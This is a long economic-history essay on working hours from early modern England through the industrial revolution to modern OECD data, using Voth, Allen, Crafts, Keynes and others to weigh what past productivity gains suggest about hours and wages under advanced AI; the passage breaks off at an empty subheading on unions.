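Many labourers had no steady employer. Stephenson's *Industriousness and precarity* uses records from building sites, where employers sometimes wrote down who worked on which days. Sites operated six days a week, but many people worked only three or four. Work slowed every winter. At St Paul's Cathedral in London between 1700 and 1710, one mason contractor's team worked about 45 per cent fewer days in January to March than in June to August. Building workers also lost time looking for their next job.

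Stephenson thinks most workers worked fewer days a year than the 250 or 300 usually assumed. With a six-day week, an average of 300 days would mean missing only about two weeks of work a year. She calls the case for an industrious revolution before factories "a bit shaky".

Her findings are a serious problem for the London half of Allen and Weisdorf's argument. They had no separate estimates of builders' working days before 1750, so they used the same mostly rural figures as for farm workers. A builder who worked 286 days and needed 140 had half his pay left over. *Days Worked and Seasonality Patterns of Work in Eighteenth Century Denmark* (Jensen, Radu and Sharp, 2019) cites Stephenson's estimate of only 180 days a year, taken from the St Paul's mason's books. At 180 days, the share left over falls to 22 per cent. It was probably smaller in 1700–10, when the number of days needed was still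 falling. Stephenson adds that many recorded "wages" were what the client paid for labour. If contractors kept some of that money, builders needed to work more days than Allen and Weisdorf calculated.

A mason absent from St Paul's may have been working elsewhere, so 180 days is probably too low for a whole year's work. The size of the London margin is therefore very uncertain, but some margin is likely because the number of days needed fell so much.

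Jensen and colleagues find a similar pattern of interrupted work on Danish manors. In 250 records that give both the length of a job and the days worked, labourers averaged about 5.6 days a week, which would come to 292 days over a full year. But the manors hired far fewer people in winter. Jensen and colleagues assume that everyone worked full-time in May, the busiest month, and estimate work in the other months in proportion to the days the manors paid for. They estimate about one day of work a week in February and 184 days over the whole year.

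This estimate covers the work the manors offered, and a labourer may also have spent the winter threshing for a neighbour or looking after his own plot. The working year seems to have lengthened during the century, although the estimates for single decades vary widely, from 80 days in the 1730s to a peak of 184 in the 1780s. The number of days an unskilled man needed to work to support his family at bare subsistence rose from about 200 to about 300. Jensen and colleagues therefore think Danes worked more out of necessity. Many would have needed more work than the manors offered.

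### Was there leisure to give up?

Whittle and colleagues study the question using court records from rural England between 1500 and 1700. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw something, such as milking a cow or carrying grain to market. The researchers collected about 9,650 of these tasks, including unpaid housework and care. In their analysis of the week, they left out tasks closely connected with the alleged crime and gave women's and men's tasks equal weight.

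Monday was one of the busiest days, with 737 tasks compared with 539 on Wednesday. This counts against the idea that workers outside London commonly took Monday off, a custom known as "Saint Monday". Even Sunday had 521 tasks. These included feeding animals, cooking and caring for children, but over a third were for someone outside the household. Some people also worked on holy days. For example, two men were ploughing a field in Yorkshire on Lady Day in 1696.

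Whittle and colleagues conclude that rural people had little spare leisure to exchange for goods, since their days were already long. They acknowledge that their data are not well suited to measuring change over time. The data also show how work was spread over the week rather than how much each person did. If labourers each worked four days a week but took different days off, the village would still look busy from Monday to Saturday. The court records are therefore compatible with Stephenson's three or four days on a building site.

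The records are more informative about women. Whittle (2024), in *Putting women back into the early modern economy*, uses the same kind of evidence to estimate that women did 44 per cent of the work in the economy, compared with a conventional estimate of 30 per cent. If wives were already this busy, any increase in their paid work probably mostly replaced unpaid work, so a rise in paid hours would overstate how much leisure families lost.

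Some men also had no room for longer hours. Rosenband, in *The Industrious Revolution*, describes papermakers in England and France who already worked twelve-hour days, six days a week, before de Vries's revolution. They had fixed daily quotas and would stop work if a master tried to raise them. When demand for paper grew, manufacturers built more mills and eventually turned to a papermaking machine. This is only one trade, but it shows that new consumer demand could lead to machines without first making people work longer.

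### Why the reason for longer hours matters

Suppose two labourers each go from working 200 days a year to 250. The first man's daily pay buys as much as before, so he can consume a quarter more. He could have kept the 50 days off but preferred the goods. The second man's daily pay buys a fifth less, so he has to work the extra 50 days to consume what he did before. The first has probably gained and the second has certainly lost, but a record of days worked would be the same for both.

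Even the first man's gain is somewhat doubtful. De Vries notes that people buy many goods to look respectable, and that these goods do less for a buyer's respectability when others buy them too. If everyone on a street bought a clock, each family may have worked longer mainly to keep its social standing.

A forecast that working hours will hold up under advanced AI has the same ambiguity. Hours might hold up because AI creates new things that people want to buy, or because it lowers the pay of workers who still have to cover rent and food. Forecasters usually apply a negative hours elasticity to rising pay and predict more free time. If pay falls, the same elasticity implies longer hours, provided people can find the work. The Danish labourers often couldn't, and their short working year would be easy to mistake for leisure. To tell these cases apart, forecasters also need to predict what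 an hour's pay will buy and whether people can get as much work as they want.

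## The industrial revolution: longer hours and little gain, 1750 to 1850

Between 1750 and 1850 British manufacturers adopted spinning machines, steam engines and power looms. Economists who write about AI often look back to this period, because machines took over work that had supported hundreds of thousands of families. According to the best-known estimates, working hours rose by almost a third, although they should have fallen if people usually take part of a productivity gain as free time.

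### What witnesses were doing at the time of the crime

The estimates come from witness statements in criminal trials. Witnesses often mentioned what they were doing when they saw a theft or a suspect running away, and the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth treats these statements as a survey of how people spent their time. In *The Longest Years* (2001), he compares this to modern studies in which volunteers carry a device that beeps at random and write down what they are doing. If they are working at a third of the beeps, they work eight hours a day on average.

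People don't witness crimes while they are asleep, so Voth applies the share of witnesses who were at work only to waking hours. If people sleep for eight hours and 45 per cent of witnesses were at work, the average is 45 per cent of 16 hours, or 7 hours and 12 minutes a day, including Sundays and holidays. Crimes also cluster at certain times of day, so he gives more weight to witnesses from hours with few reports.

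His witnesses appeared at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and at courts in the north of England. His annual totals correspond to about 17 waking hours a day. For 1760, when 41.5 per cent of witnesses were at work, the sum is:

0.415 × 17 hours × 365 days ≈ 2,575 hours a year

| Year | Witnesses | Share at work | Hours per year | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 686 | 41.5% | 2,576 | 2,284–2,868 |
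| 1800 | 817 | 53.6% | 3,328 | 3,060–3,596 |
| 1830 | 194 | 54.1% | 3,356 | 2,784–3,928 |

Voth estimates that the working year lengthened by 780 hours between 1760 and 1830, with a 95 per cent range of 138 to 1,422. That is a 30 per cent increase, although the text of his paper gives 23 per cent as the most likely value. The lower figure may come from a separate calculation by sector, which shows a rise of 23.4 per cent between 1750 and 1800. To calculate the growth of total labour, Voth uses an increase in the working year of 0.38 per cent a year, which compounds to 30 per cent over seventy years.

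*Did women have an industrious revolution?*, a later study of the Old Bailey records, identifies a bias in the method. A shopkeeper robbed at work becomes a witness, while a woman sewing in a back room sees few crimes and so rarely testifies. The study estimates that women did 3,070 hours of paid work a year in the 1750s, but only 2,298 if it leaves out activities closely connected with the crime. Errors that large make the estimate for any one year unreliable. The change over time is more reliable, provided the bias stayed about the same.

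Most of Voth's witnesses were men. The later study finds that London women's paid hours rose by only 3 to 10 per cent between the 1750s and about 1830. A 30 per cent increase is therefore too high for adults as a whole, even if it is right for men.

### More working days and the decline of Saint Monday

The working day in London stayed at about eleven hours, excluding meals, between the 1750s and around 1800. Voth (1998), in *Time and Work in Eighteenth-Century London*, found that in the 1750s the average witness started work at about 6:50 in the morning and stopped at about 6:50 in the evening. Around 1800 the times were 6:33 and 7:07, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

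The added hours came from working more days. In the 1750s the odds of finding a witness at work were about 40 per cent lower on Mondays than on the rest of the week, which made Monday almost as quiet as Sunday. The odds were also about half as high on the 46 official holidays as on other days. By 1800 neither difference was statistically significant. At eleven hours a day, the 752 hours that people added between 1760 and 1800 come to 68 days, equal to every Monday in the year plus 16 holidays.

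The historian E. P. Thompson blamed the factory for the end of "Saint Monday", the artisans' custom of spending Monday recovering from the weekend. In his account, they worked slowly on Tuesday and rushed to finish by Saturday, but a mill owner needed everyone at the machines at the same time every day. Thompson wrote that entering a mill meant falling from "a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant". Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, add that owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit another mill, so a worker who disliked a mill's rules had few other places to go.

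Factory discipline was harsh, but it can't explain most of Voth's increase. Nearly all of the rise came before 1800, and most of his witnesses lived in London, far from the cotton mills. His figures by sector also point away from factories:

| Year | Hours in farming | Hours in manufacturing | Hours in trade and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2,311 | 3,614 | 2,510 |
| 1800 | 3,431 | 3,028 | 3,365 |
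| 1830 | 2,762 | 3,430 | 3,340 |

Hours in manufacturing were already very long in 1750 and did not rise. Shopkeepers, porters and servants account for much of the overall increase. Each figure for agriculture rests on only 19 to 35 witnesses, so the rise and fall in agricultural hours could be partly chance.

Saint Monday was also less widespread than Thompson believed. Whittle and colleagues found that Monday was a busy day in rural England before 1700, and women in London were already working on Mondays in the 1750s. But according to historians whom Voth cites, the custom did not decline in Birmingham until after 1850.

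### A third more goods for a third more work

Consumption per head grew by 0.38 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 30 per cent in total. Voth asks how much of this gain remains after subtracting the value of the free time people gave up. He values an hour of leisure at the consumption that an hour of work brought in.

A simplified version of the calculation sets consumption in 1760 at 100. People worked 2,576 hours that year, so each hour was worth about 0.039. By 1830 consumption was about 130, but people had lost 780 hours of free time a year. At 0.039 an hour, that loss is worth about 30, which cancels the gain. Voth's full calculation leaves growth of 0.04 per cent a year if he values leisure at the 1760 rate and 0.05 per cent at the 1831 rate, or about 3 per cent in total over seventy years.

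The result depends heavily on the estimate of hours. At the bottom of Voth's range, people lost 138 hours of leisure, worth about 5, and kept most of the gain. At the top, they lost 1,422 hours, worth 55, and were much worse off than their grandparents. The result also depends on the value placed on leisure. A porter who had spent his Mondays looking for work lost little when he found some, but Voth's method values that time the same as anyone else's leisure.

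### Farm families who needed a second income

Farm workers had an obvious reason to work more. Allen and Weisdorf calculate that a father needed about 250 days' pay to buy his family's basic goods for the year in 1750, and 391 days' pay in 1818. Because 391 days is more than a year, either the family had to consume less or someone else had to earn.

Families were also growing. Allen and Weisdorf estimate that in 1800 a farm worker needed 425 days' pay to support his household but worked 343 days. His wife and children would have had to earn the other 82 days' pay, or 19 per cent of the family's income. Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries found that women and children in poor farming families earned about 18 per cent between 1787 and 1815. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 343 days are estimated from Voth's 35 agricultural witnesses in 1800 and an assumed ten-hour day.

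By about 1830 a father needed only 285 days' pay, and Voth's estimate of days worked in agriculture had fallen to 276. The estimated working year rose and fell with the number of days' pay needed for basic goods. This fits Allen and Weisdorf's view that farm workers aimed for a fixed standard of living, but two changes estimated from so few witnesses are weak support for it.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, who later wrote *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, argued in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him. Allen compares output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living:

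| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

By his estimates, the labour share fell from about 60 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, and returned to its old level by about 1900. The profit share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

Allen argues that wages paused because the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce at first. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Owners saved part of their profits and built more mills, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these events, so he suspects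 they were incidental. But he chose the model's settings to fit British history, so a good fit doesn't rule out the other causes.

#### Did annual incomes rise?

If people were working more days, income estimates based on the usual assumption of a 250-day year omit part of what they earned. Humphries and Weisdorf's series for men on annual contracts includes those earnings.

| | 1780–90 | 1840–50 | Change |
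|---|---|---|---|
| Annual worker's income, in baskets | 2.89 | 3.83 | +33% |
| Income from 250 days' wages, in baskets | 2.37 | 2.71 | +14% |
| Implied days | 305 | 353 | +16% |
| Output per head (1700 = 100) | 123 | 172 | +40% |

On these figures, annual incomes came much closer to keeping up with output than day wages did. But about half of the increase came from working more days, which left workers with less free time. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people worked a longer year because they wanted more goods or because they had no alternative.

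The 353-day figure is implausibly high and rests on only 20 annual payments for the decade. Men on annual contracts had probably come to earn more per day than casual labourers. If so, their incomes overstate how well casual labourers did.

#### Three accounts of the labour share

Humphries and Weisdorf also estimate the labour share over six centuries. It peaked at more than 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century, fell below 60 per cent during early industrialization and recovered to 65 per cent by about 1850. They set the share at 60 per cent in 1800 to match Allen's figure, so only the changes in their series are independent evidence. After 1800, Allen's series falls for several more decades, while theirs recovers.

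They point out that the recent American decline, from 65 to 60 per cent, is well within the historical range and may be temporary. This is little reassurance to anyone working now, because the fall from the Elizabethan peak lasted about two centuries.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, finds that the labour share changed little. Wages grew about as fast as output per worker when measured against the prices of what firms sold, but more slowly when measured against the prices of what workers bought, such as food and rent. Workers' purchasing power can therefore grow more slowly than productivity without owners taking a larger share of income.

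Estimates of real wage growth vary widely with the choice of wage and price data. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, average real wages rose by 21 per cent between 1770 and 1833 on one leading series and by 40 per cent on Gregory Clark's. Clark argues that workers gained more than owners did. Allen rejects both Clark's wage series and his output series.

#### How little output per hour rose

These comparisons mostly concern output per worker, which rises if people work longer. Allen's growth rates imply that output per worker rose by about 34 per cent between 1760 and 1830. If hours rose by 30 per cent, output per hour rose by only 3 per cent over those seventy years. Between 1760 and 1800, output per hour would have fallen by 14 per cent. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that Voth's estimate of the increase in hours is too high for the country as a whole.

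Even if the true increase in hours was half as large, output per hour grew very slowly before 1830. The period therefore provides little evidence about how people divide a large productivity gain between goods and free time.

### Hand spinners and handloom weavers

The national averages don't show what happened to people whose work machines took over. Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Acemoglu and Johnson report that machines had cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and to 300 by about 1795.

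Hand spinners lost their trade, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving because it was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home. After riots in 1779, workers stopped trying to keep spinning machines out. Historians call the following two decades the golden age of weaving, when a weaver may have earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

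The power loom then mechanized weaving too, and pay collapsed:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly earnings | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly wage | 121 pence | 124 pence |

Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so when the rate fell, a weaver had to make more cloth to earn the same. By the 1830s many seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, and the extra cloth probably pushed rates down further. Average earnings in 1830 were 75 pence a week, less than a weaver had earned in a day during the golden age.

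Some of this evidence comes from weavers who were asking Parliament for help and had reason to exaggerate. But a parliamentary committee that compared earnings with food prices found that a week's income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. Observers with no sympathy for the weavers also confirmed their poverty.

Few weavers could move into the factories. In 1820 mills employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and the owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for a factory wage.

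This was displacement, but counting jobs or hours would not have revealed it. The number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820, and those who remained in the trade worked longer as their pay fell. A forecaster who correctly predicted full employment for weavers would have missed the collapse in their standard of living.

The power loom was only one cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a hand weaver. Yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815, while factory wages barely changed. Too many people had probably crowded into weaving because it was easy to enter. The machines mattered more later. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of the machines could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver,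 and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

### The weavers as a warning about AI

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' poverty persuaded him, although the evidence is circumstantial.

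They use the case to challenge the belief that higher productivity always raises wages. The wage an employer will offer depends on how much an additional worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose ten handloom weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and a factory with power looms makes 200 yards with four workers. Average output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 50. But a fifth worker with no loom to tend would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one.

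Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation can benefit workers if it creates enough work in related trades, as spinning machines did for weavers, or if employers create new tasks for people. Railways and heavy industry created such work on a large scale after about 1850. Workers also need the power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Wages rose more reliably once workers had votes and unions.

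The two economists fear that workers will repeat the weavers' experience if firms use AI mainly to replace people and to monitor those who remain. They think firms could instead use it to give people better information and new kinds of work, and that governments can influence which use firms choose. Knowable Magazine reports that they also call for retraining programmes. The MIT Stone Center (2026) has restated the argument based on the weavers' experience.

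#### Objections to the comparison

ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, objects that the industrial revolution was too slow to be a guide (2020). Citing Crafts, it puts productivity growth at less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830. American productivity grew more than five times as fast in the year to the third quarter of 2026. From 1770 to 1820 output per worker rose by 16 per cent and wages by 12 per cent, so workers received most of a very small gain. Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting workers' share of income.

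Britain's population was also growing quickly. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that slow wage growth may even have been a good outcome given this growth. Without new technology, so many extra workers might have driven wages down. The population of rich countries now grows much more slowly, so their wages should face less of this pressure.

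These are good objections to using Engels' pause as a forecast for a whole economy. They weaken the example of the weavers much less, because the weavers' earnings collapsed whichever national wage series is right. Faster productivity growth would give a country more income to share, but people in an affected occupation would have less time to leave it.

AI is also a broader technology than cotton machinery, which makes the comparison more worrying. Cotton made up only 7 to 8 per cent of the British economy in 1811–13, and no other industry had yet replaced artisans with factory machines on a similar scale. Even so, the weavers had few other jobs to move into, because machines already did most of the spinning. Hand spinners had fared better because weaving still needed people. If AI automates many occupations at once, it is more likely to have also taken over the jobs that displaced workers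 would have moved into.

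## How hours fell after 1850 and what became of Keynes's forecast

The trend reversed in the second half of the nineteenth century. Factory workers in today's rich countries worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1870, but by 2000 they worked between 1,600 and 2,000, for much higher pay. This fall in hours is the best evidence that people take part of a productivity gain as free time. But it was uneven, and in the United States it had almost stopped by 1950.

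### From 3,000 hours to fewer than 2,000

The most widely used figures come from the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, whose series begins in 1870. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) extends it to the present. In the extended series, hours fell slowly until 1913, steeply from then until 1938, and more slowly and less evenly after the Second World War. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025), the early figures cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job. Part-timers therefore lower only the later figures, which exaggerates the fall.

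Gilmore, in *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, avoids this problem by following one sector throughout. The calculation multiplies the average working week by 52 and subtracts holidays and paid leave:

| Hours per year in manufacturing | 1870 | 1910 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,875 | 2,516 | 2,186 | 1,986 | 1,867 |
| France | 3,224 | 2,799 | 2,101 | 1,801 | 1,616 |
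| Germany | 3,040 | 2,688 | 2,215 | 1,876 | 1,648 |
| United States | 3,203 | 2,815 | 1,961 | 1,921 | 1,958 |

Factory workers were not typical of the workforce in 1870, when many people still worked on farms and had less to do in winter. In a survey of American working hours, the economic historian Robert Whaples cites an estimate that annual hours across the US economy rose by about 10 per cent during the nineteenth century, as people left farming for steadier jobs. The fall in hours since 1870 was therefore probably smaller for the average worker than for the average factory worker.

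Most of the fall in annual hours came from a shorter week. A German factory worker's week shrank from 61 hours in the 1870s to about 38 in 2000, which accounts for roughly 1,200 of the 1,400 hours lost. The rest came from holidays and leave, which grew from 13 days a year to 43.

American workers got a shorter day before they got a two-day weekend. The economist Dora Costa, whom Our World in Data quotes, found that a typical American worked ten hours a day, six days a week in the 1880s. By 1920 this had fallen to eight hours a day, still six days a week, and by 1940 to eight hours a day, five days a week.

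Hours in Britain followed a similar path, according to *Britain isn't post-work* (Bell and Slaughter, 2024). The average working week fell from almost 65 hours in 1850 to about 32 now, including part-timers. Workers gained shorter days in the nineteenth century. They also gained free Saturday afternoons, partly in exchange for giving up Saint Monday, the custom of taking Mondays off. The two-day weekend spread from the 1930s, and longer paid holidays followed in the 1960s and 1990s.

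### Did workers buy free time with higher wages?

In a survey of economic historians that Whaples published in 1995, more than 80 per cent agreed that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason the American factory week shortened before the Great Depression. About two thirds rejected the view that unions were the main cause.

Whaples tested this on the years around the First World War, using data from 274 cities and 118 industries. He attributes about half of the fall in hours to the rise in real wages, which grew by more than 18 per cent between 1914 and 1919. He attributes about a fifth to lower immigration, which left employers with fewer workers willing to work long hours, and about a seventh to the growth of unions.

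His comparison between cities suggests a smaller role for wages. Where wages were 1 per cent higher, hours were only 0.05 to 0.13 per cent lower. At that rate, an 18 per cent rise in wages would shorten the week by about 1 to 2 per cent, but the average factory week fell by 8 per cent, from 55.1 hours to 50.8. Wages may have had a stronger effect over time than between cities, or something else that changed during the war may have caused the decline attributed to wages.

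Recent British experience fits the wage explanation better. In the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was growing quickly, the average working week shortened by about 15 minutes every year. Bell and Slaughter note that after the 2008 financial crisis, productivity growth almost disappeared and hours stopped falling.

The Netherlands is the hardest case for the wage explanation. In Gilmore's figures, the Dutch factory week fell from 60 hours in the 1910s to 48 in the 1920s. With an hours elasticity of −0.15, pay would have had to rise more than fourfold in about ten years to produce that fall. The French week also dropped, from 58 hours to 48, and the British from 52 to 47. Workers in countries with different wages are unlikely to have all decided, within a few years, that they wanted a week of about 48 hours.

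### Strikes, laws and the eight-hour day

The shared date has a political explanation. Governments across western Europe passed eight-hour laws just after the First World War, and the ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919) made eight hours a day and 48 a week the international standard for industry. (The International Labour Organisation, or ILO, had been founded that year.)

Rasmussen and Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* that governments and wealthy elites made such concessions because they feared a revolution like Russia's. They measured the threat partly by whether a country's radicals attended the founding meeting of the Communist International in 1919. Countries facing a greater threat expanded social policy more. But radicals may have been strongest where workers were already well organized, so the measure could partly reflect ordinary union pressure.

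Laws explain less of the nineteenth-century fall in hours. Britain's Factory Acts first protected children, with the 1833 act limiting those under 13 to eight hours a day, and Parliament extended limits to women in the 1840s. Limits on men's hours came much later, yet the average factory week shortened from about 63 hours in the 1850s to 55 in the 1890s. The acts may have shortened men's hours indirectly, since a mill that relied on women and children could hardly keep running after they went home.

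The United States is the best counterexample to the idea that laws alone shortened working hours. Hours fell there even though only about 12 per cent of employees had a legal limit on their hours in 1920, most of them women and children. Whaples finds that state limits had little effect on a city's average hours once he accounts for other differences, perhaps because legislators acted after hours had already fallen.

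Government pressure and scarce labor, as well as workers' individual choices, shortened the American work week. During the First World War, unemployment was very low and the federal government needed to avoid strikes. Its National War Labor Board almost always awarded a basic eight-hour day when a dispute involved hours. Steelworkers at blast furnaces still commonly worked 84 hours a week, and their strike in 1919 failed. US Steel cut the day from twelve hours to eight only in 1923, after pressure from President Harding and new limits on immigration.

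The end of slavery shows most clearly that working hours depend on control over one's time as well as on pay. Whaples cites estimates that annual hours per head among African Americans fell by 26 to 35 per cent after emancipation. They were still very poor, so the fall had much more to do with freedom from coercion than with the usual tendency to work less as income rises.

### Did shorter days pay for themselves?

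Tired people work slowly and make mistakes, so a shorter day might reduce output only a little. Josephine Goldmark collected evidence for this in *Fatigue and Efficiency* (1912), and studies of munitions workers during the First World War also suggested it. Henry Ford adopted the five-day week in 1926, although many other employers thought that cutting the week below about 48 hours would bring no further productivity gains.

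This research came too late to have caused the fall in hours before 1900. It also doesn't explain why employers fought so hard against shorter days. If a ten-hour day had produced as much as a twelve-hour one, mill owners would have saved money on lighting and fuel by closing early. More likely, a shorter day reduced output, but by less than the owners had feared, which made it easier for them to accept once workers or governments had forced the change.

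Modern trials of a four-day week have revived the argument. In an interview with the Center for Economic and Policy Research (2025), Schor describes trials in which hundreds of companies cut the week to 32 hours without cutting pay. About 90 per cent kept the new schedule for at least a year, and many reported that productivity had stayed the same or improved. These companies volunteered, most do office work, and few could measure productivity well, so the results may not apply to a hospital or a warehouse.

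Higher productivity probably made shorter hours possible, while strikes, labour shortages and laws determined when hours fell. A forecast that applies an hours elasticity to AI's productivity gains relies on similar forces to bring hours down again. The long-run average decline combines decades in which hours hardly moved with a few years in which they fell by a fifth.

### Keynes's forecast, in two parts

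Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) at the start of the Great Depression. He argued that the widespread economic pessimism was mistaken and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought humanity might by then have solved, or nearly solved, the problem of meeting its material needs, if there were no major wars and little population growth.

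Keynes divided people's needs into two kinds. Absolute needs, such as food and shelter, don't depend on what anyone else has. Relative needs come from wanting to be better off than other people, and he accepted that these might have no limit. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on things other than earning money.

Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the little work that remained. He thought most people would still want something to do, and that three hours a day would be enough. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which would occur when people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he considered this a temporary problem. His forecast therefore assumed that everyone would work a short week rather than that some people would be jobless.

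| Measure | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British output per head | 4 to 8 times higher | 5.2 times higher by 2011 |
| British consumption per head | 4 to 8 times higher | 4.7 times higher by 2011 |
| US output per head | 4 to 8 times higher | on course for 8 times |
| US median family income | 4 to 8 times higher | on course for 3.5 times |
| British men's hours per year | 780 | 1,840 in 2011, down from 2,500 in 1931 |

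The British figures start in 1931 and come from *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). The American figures come from *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015), which projects the growth in median income between 1947 and 2012 over a full century.

Keynes was right about average living standards, even though the world had a major war and rapid population growth. His forecast was too optimistic for the typical American family, because incomes at the top grew faster than those in the middle. His forecast of a fifteen-hour week was much less accurate. British men's hours fell by 26 per cent in eighty years, while he had expected a fall of more than two thirds in a century.

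The two parts of the forecast were also hard to combine. If people work 780 hours instead of 2,500 and live eight times as well, each hour of work has to produce about 26 times as much. Even a fourfold rise in living standards would require 13 times as much. Productivity would have had to grow by about 2.6 to 3.3 per cent a year for a century. Keynes put the growth of technical efficiency in Europe at "more than 1 per cent" a year, and 1 per cent a year compounds to less than a threefold increase over a century.

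A rough calculation from Crafts's figures suggests that British output per hour rose about sevenfold between 1931 and 2011, assuming that total hours per head fell as fast as men's hours did. With that productivity, Britain could have had a fifteen-hour week in 2011 at a little over twice the living standard of 1931, but people took most of the gain as goods rather than shorter hours.

The same calculation gives an hours elasticity of about −0.16, close to the −0.15 that Bick and colleagues found across countries. Keynes's forecast implied an elasticity between −0.36 and −0.46. At −0.16, output per hour would have to rise more than a thousandfold to bring annual hours down from 2,500 to 780. An elasticity is not reliable over such a wide range. But if people responded to productivity growth as they did in the twentieth century, even very fast growth from AI would not bring a fifteen-hour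 week soon.

### Free time at the end of life

Crafts argues that Keynes's forecast looks much better when applied to a whole life. He estimates how many hours of paid work a 20-year-old British man could expect:

lifetime work = (remaining years of life − years of retirement) × annual hours

In 1931 a man of 20 could expect to live another 47.1 years, 4.7 of them in retirement. At 2,500 hours a year, he would work about 106,000 hours before retiring. By 2011 a man of 20 could expect to live another 59.4 years, 16.4 of them in retirement, and to work about 79,000 hours.

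Crafts then constructs the forecast of lifetime working hours that Keynes might have made, assuming a 780-hour year, retirement at 65 and the modest gains in life expectancy that experts in the 1930s predicted.

| Expected from age 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes-style forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Hours of leisure and housework | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |
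| Share of waking life in paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

Leisure and housework together rose by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 53 per cent in the Keynes-style forecast. Crafts estimates that leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the forecast 56.5 per cent, because men now do more housework. This is partly because more married women have jobs. The figure for men's housework in 1931 is an educated guess.

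This defence of Keynes depends heavily on longer lives. Men gained about 99,000 waking hours outside paid work, about 72,000 of them because they live 12 years longer and only 27,000 because they do less paid work. Years at work hardly changed, going from 42.4 to 43.0. Keynes predicted that people would need to work much less, and by that standard he was still far off.

Crafts's calculation starts at age 20, so it leaves out the effect of longer schooling. A 2026 comparison by the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse includes it. A Swiss man in 1930 typically worked from 16 to almost 67 and died at about 72. A university student today might start a full-time career after 25, retire at 65 and live to about 90. He would average about 20 hours of work a week over his lifetime, compared with more than 40 for the man in 1930. The comparison overstates the typical decline, because people who don't go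 to university start work earlier.

Longer retirement may have kept the working week long, since people have to save for it. Crafts gives the example of a man with a final-salary pension worth two thirds of his pay, who switches to half-time work at 55. He loses half his pay for ten years, equal to five years' full pay, and half his pension. The total cost is 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11.0 years' pay at 2011 life expectancy.

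The free time is also unequally distributed. In 2011, a man with a degree could expect 19 years of retirement, while a man without qualifications could expect less than 14. If the gains from AI again come mainly as retirement, the participation rate will fall, as it would with lasting job losses.

### Why American hours stopped falling

American factory workers had a shorter year than British, French or German ones in 1950. By 2000 theirs was the longest of the four. For the whole workforce, JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute using OECD data, gives these changes:

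| Hours per worker | 1985 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,796 | −5% |
| Britain | 1,613 | 1,512 | −6% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,331 | −20% |

The institute warns against comparing levels of working hours between countries, because national statisticians use different sources. Trends are safer to compare, and Germany's is more unusual than that of the United States. Hours in Britain fell only slightly more than in America.

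Holidays account for about half of the gap in annual hours between German and American factory workers in 2000. Germans had 43 days off a year and Americans had 20, three fewer than in 1990. Most of the rest came from a German workweek that was about three hours shorter.

#### Unions and bargaining

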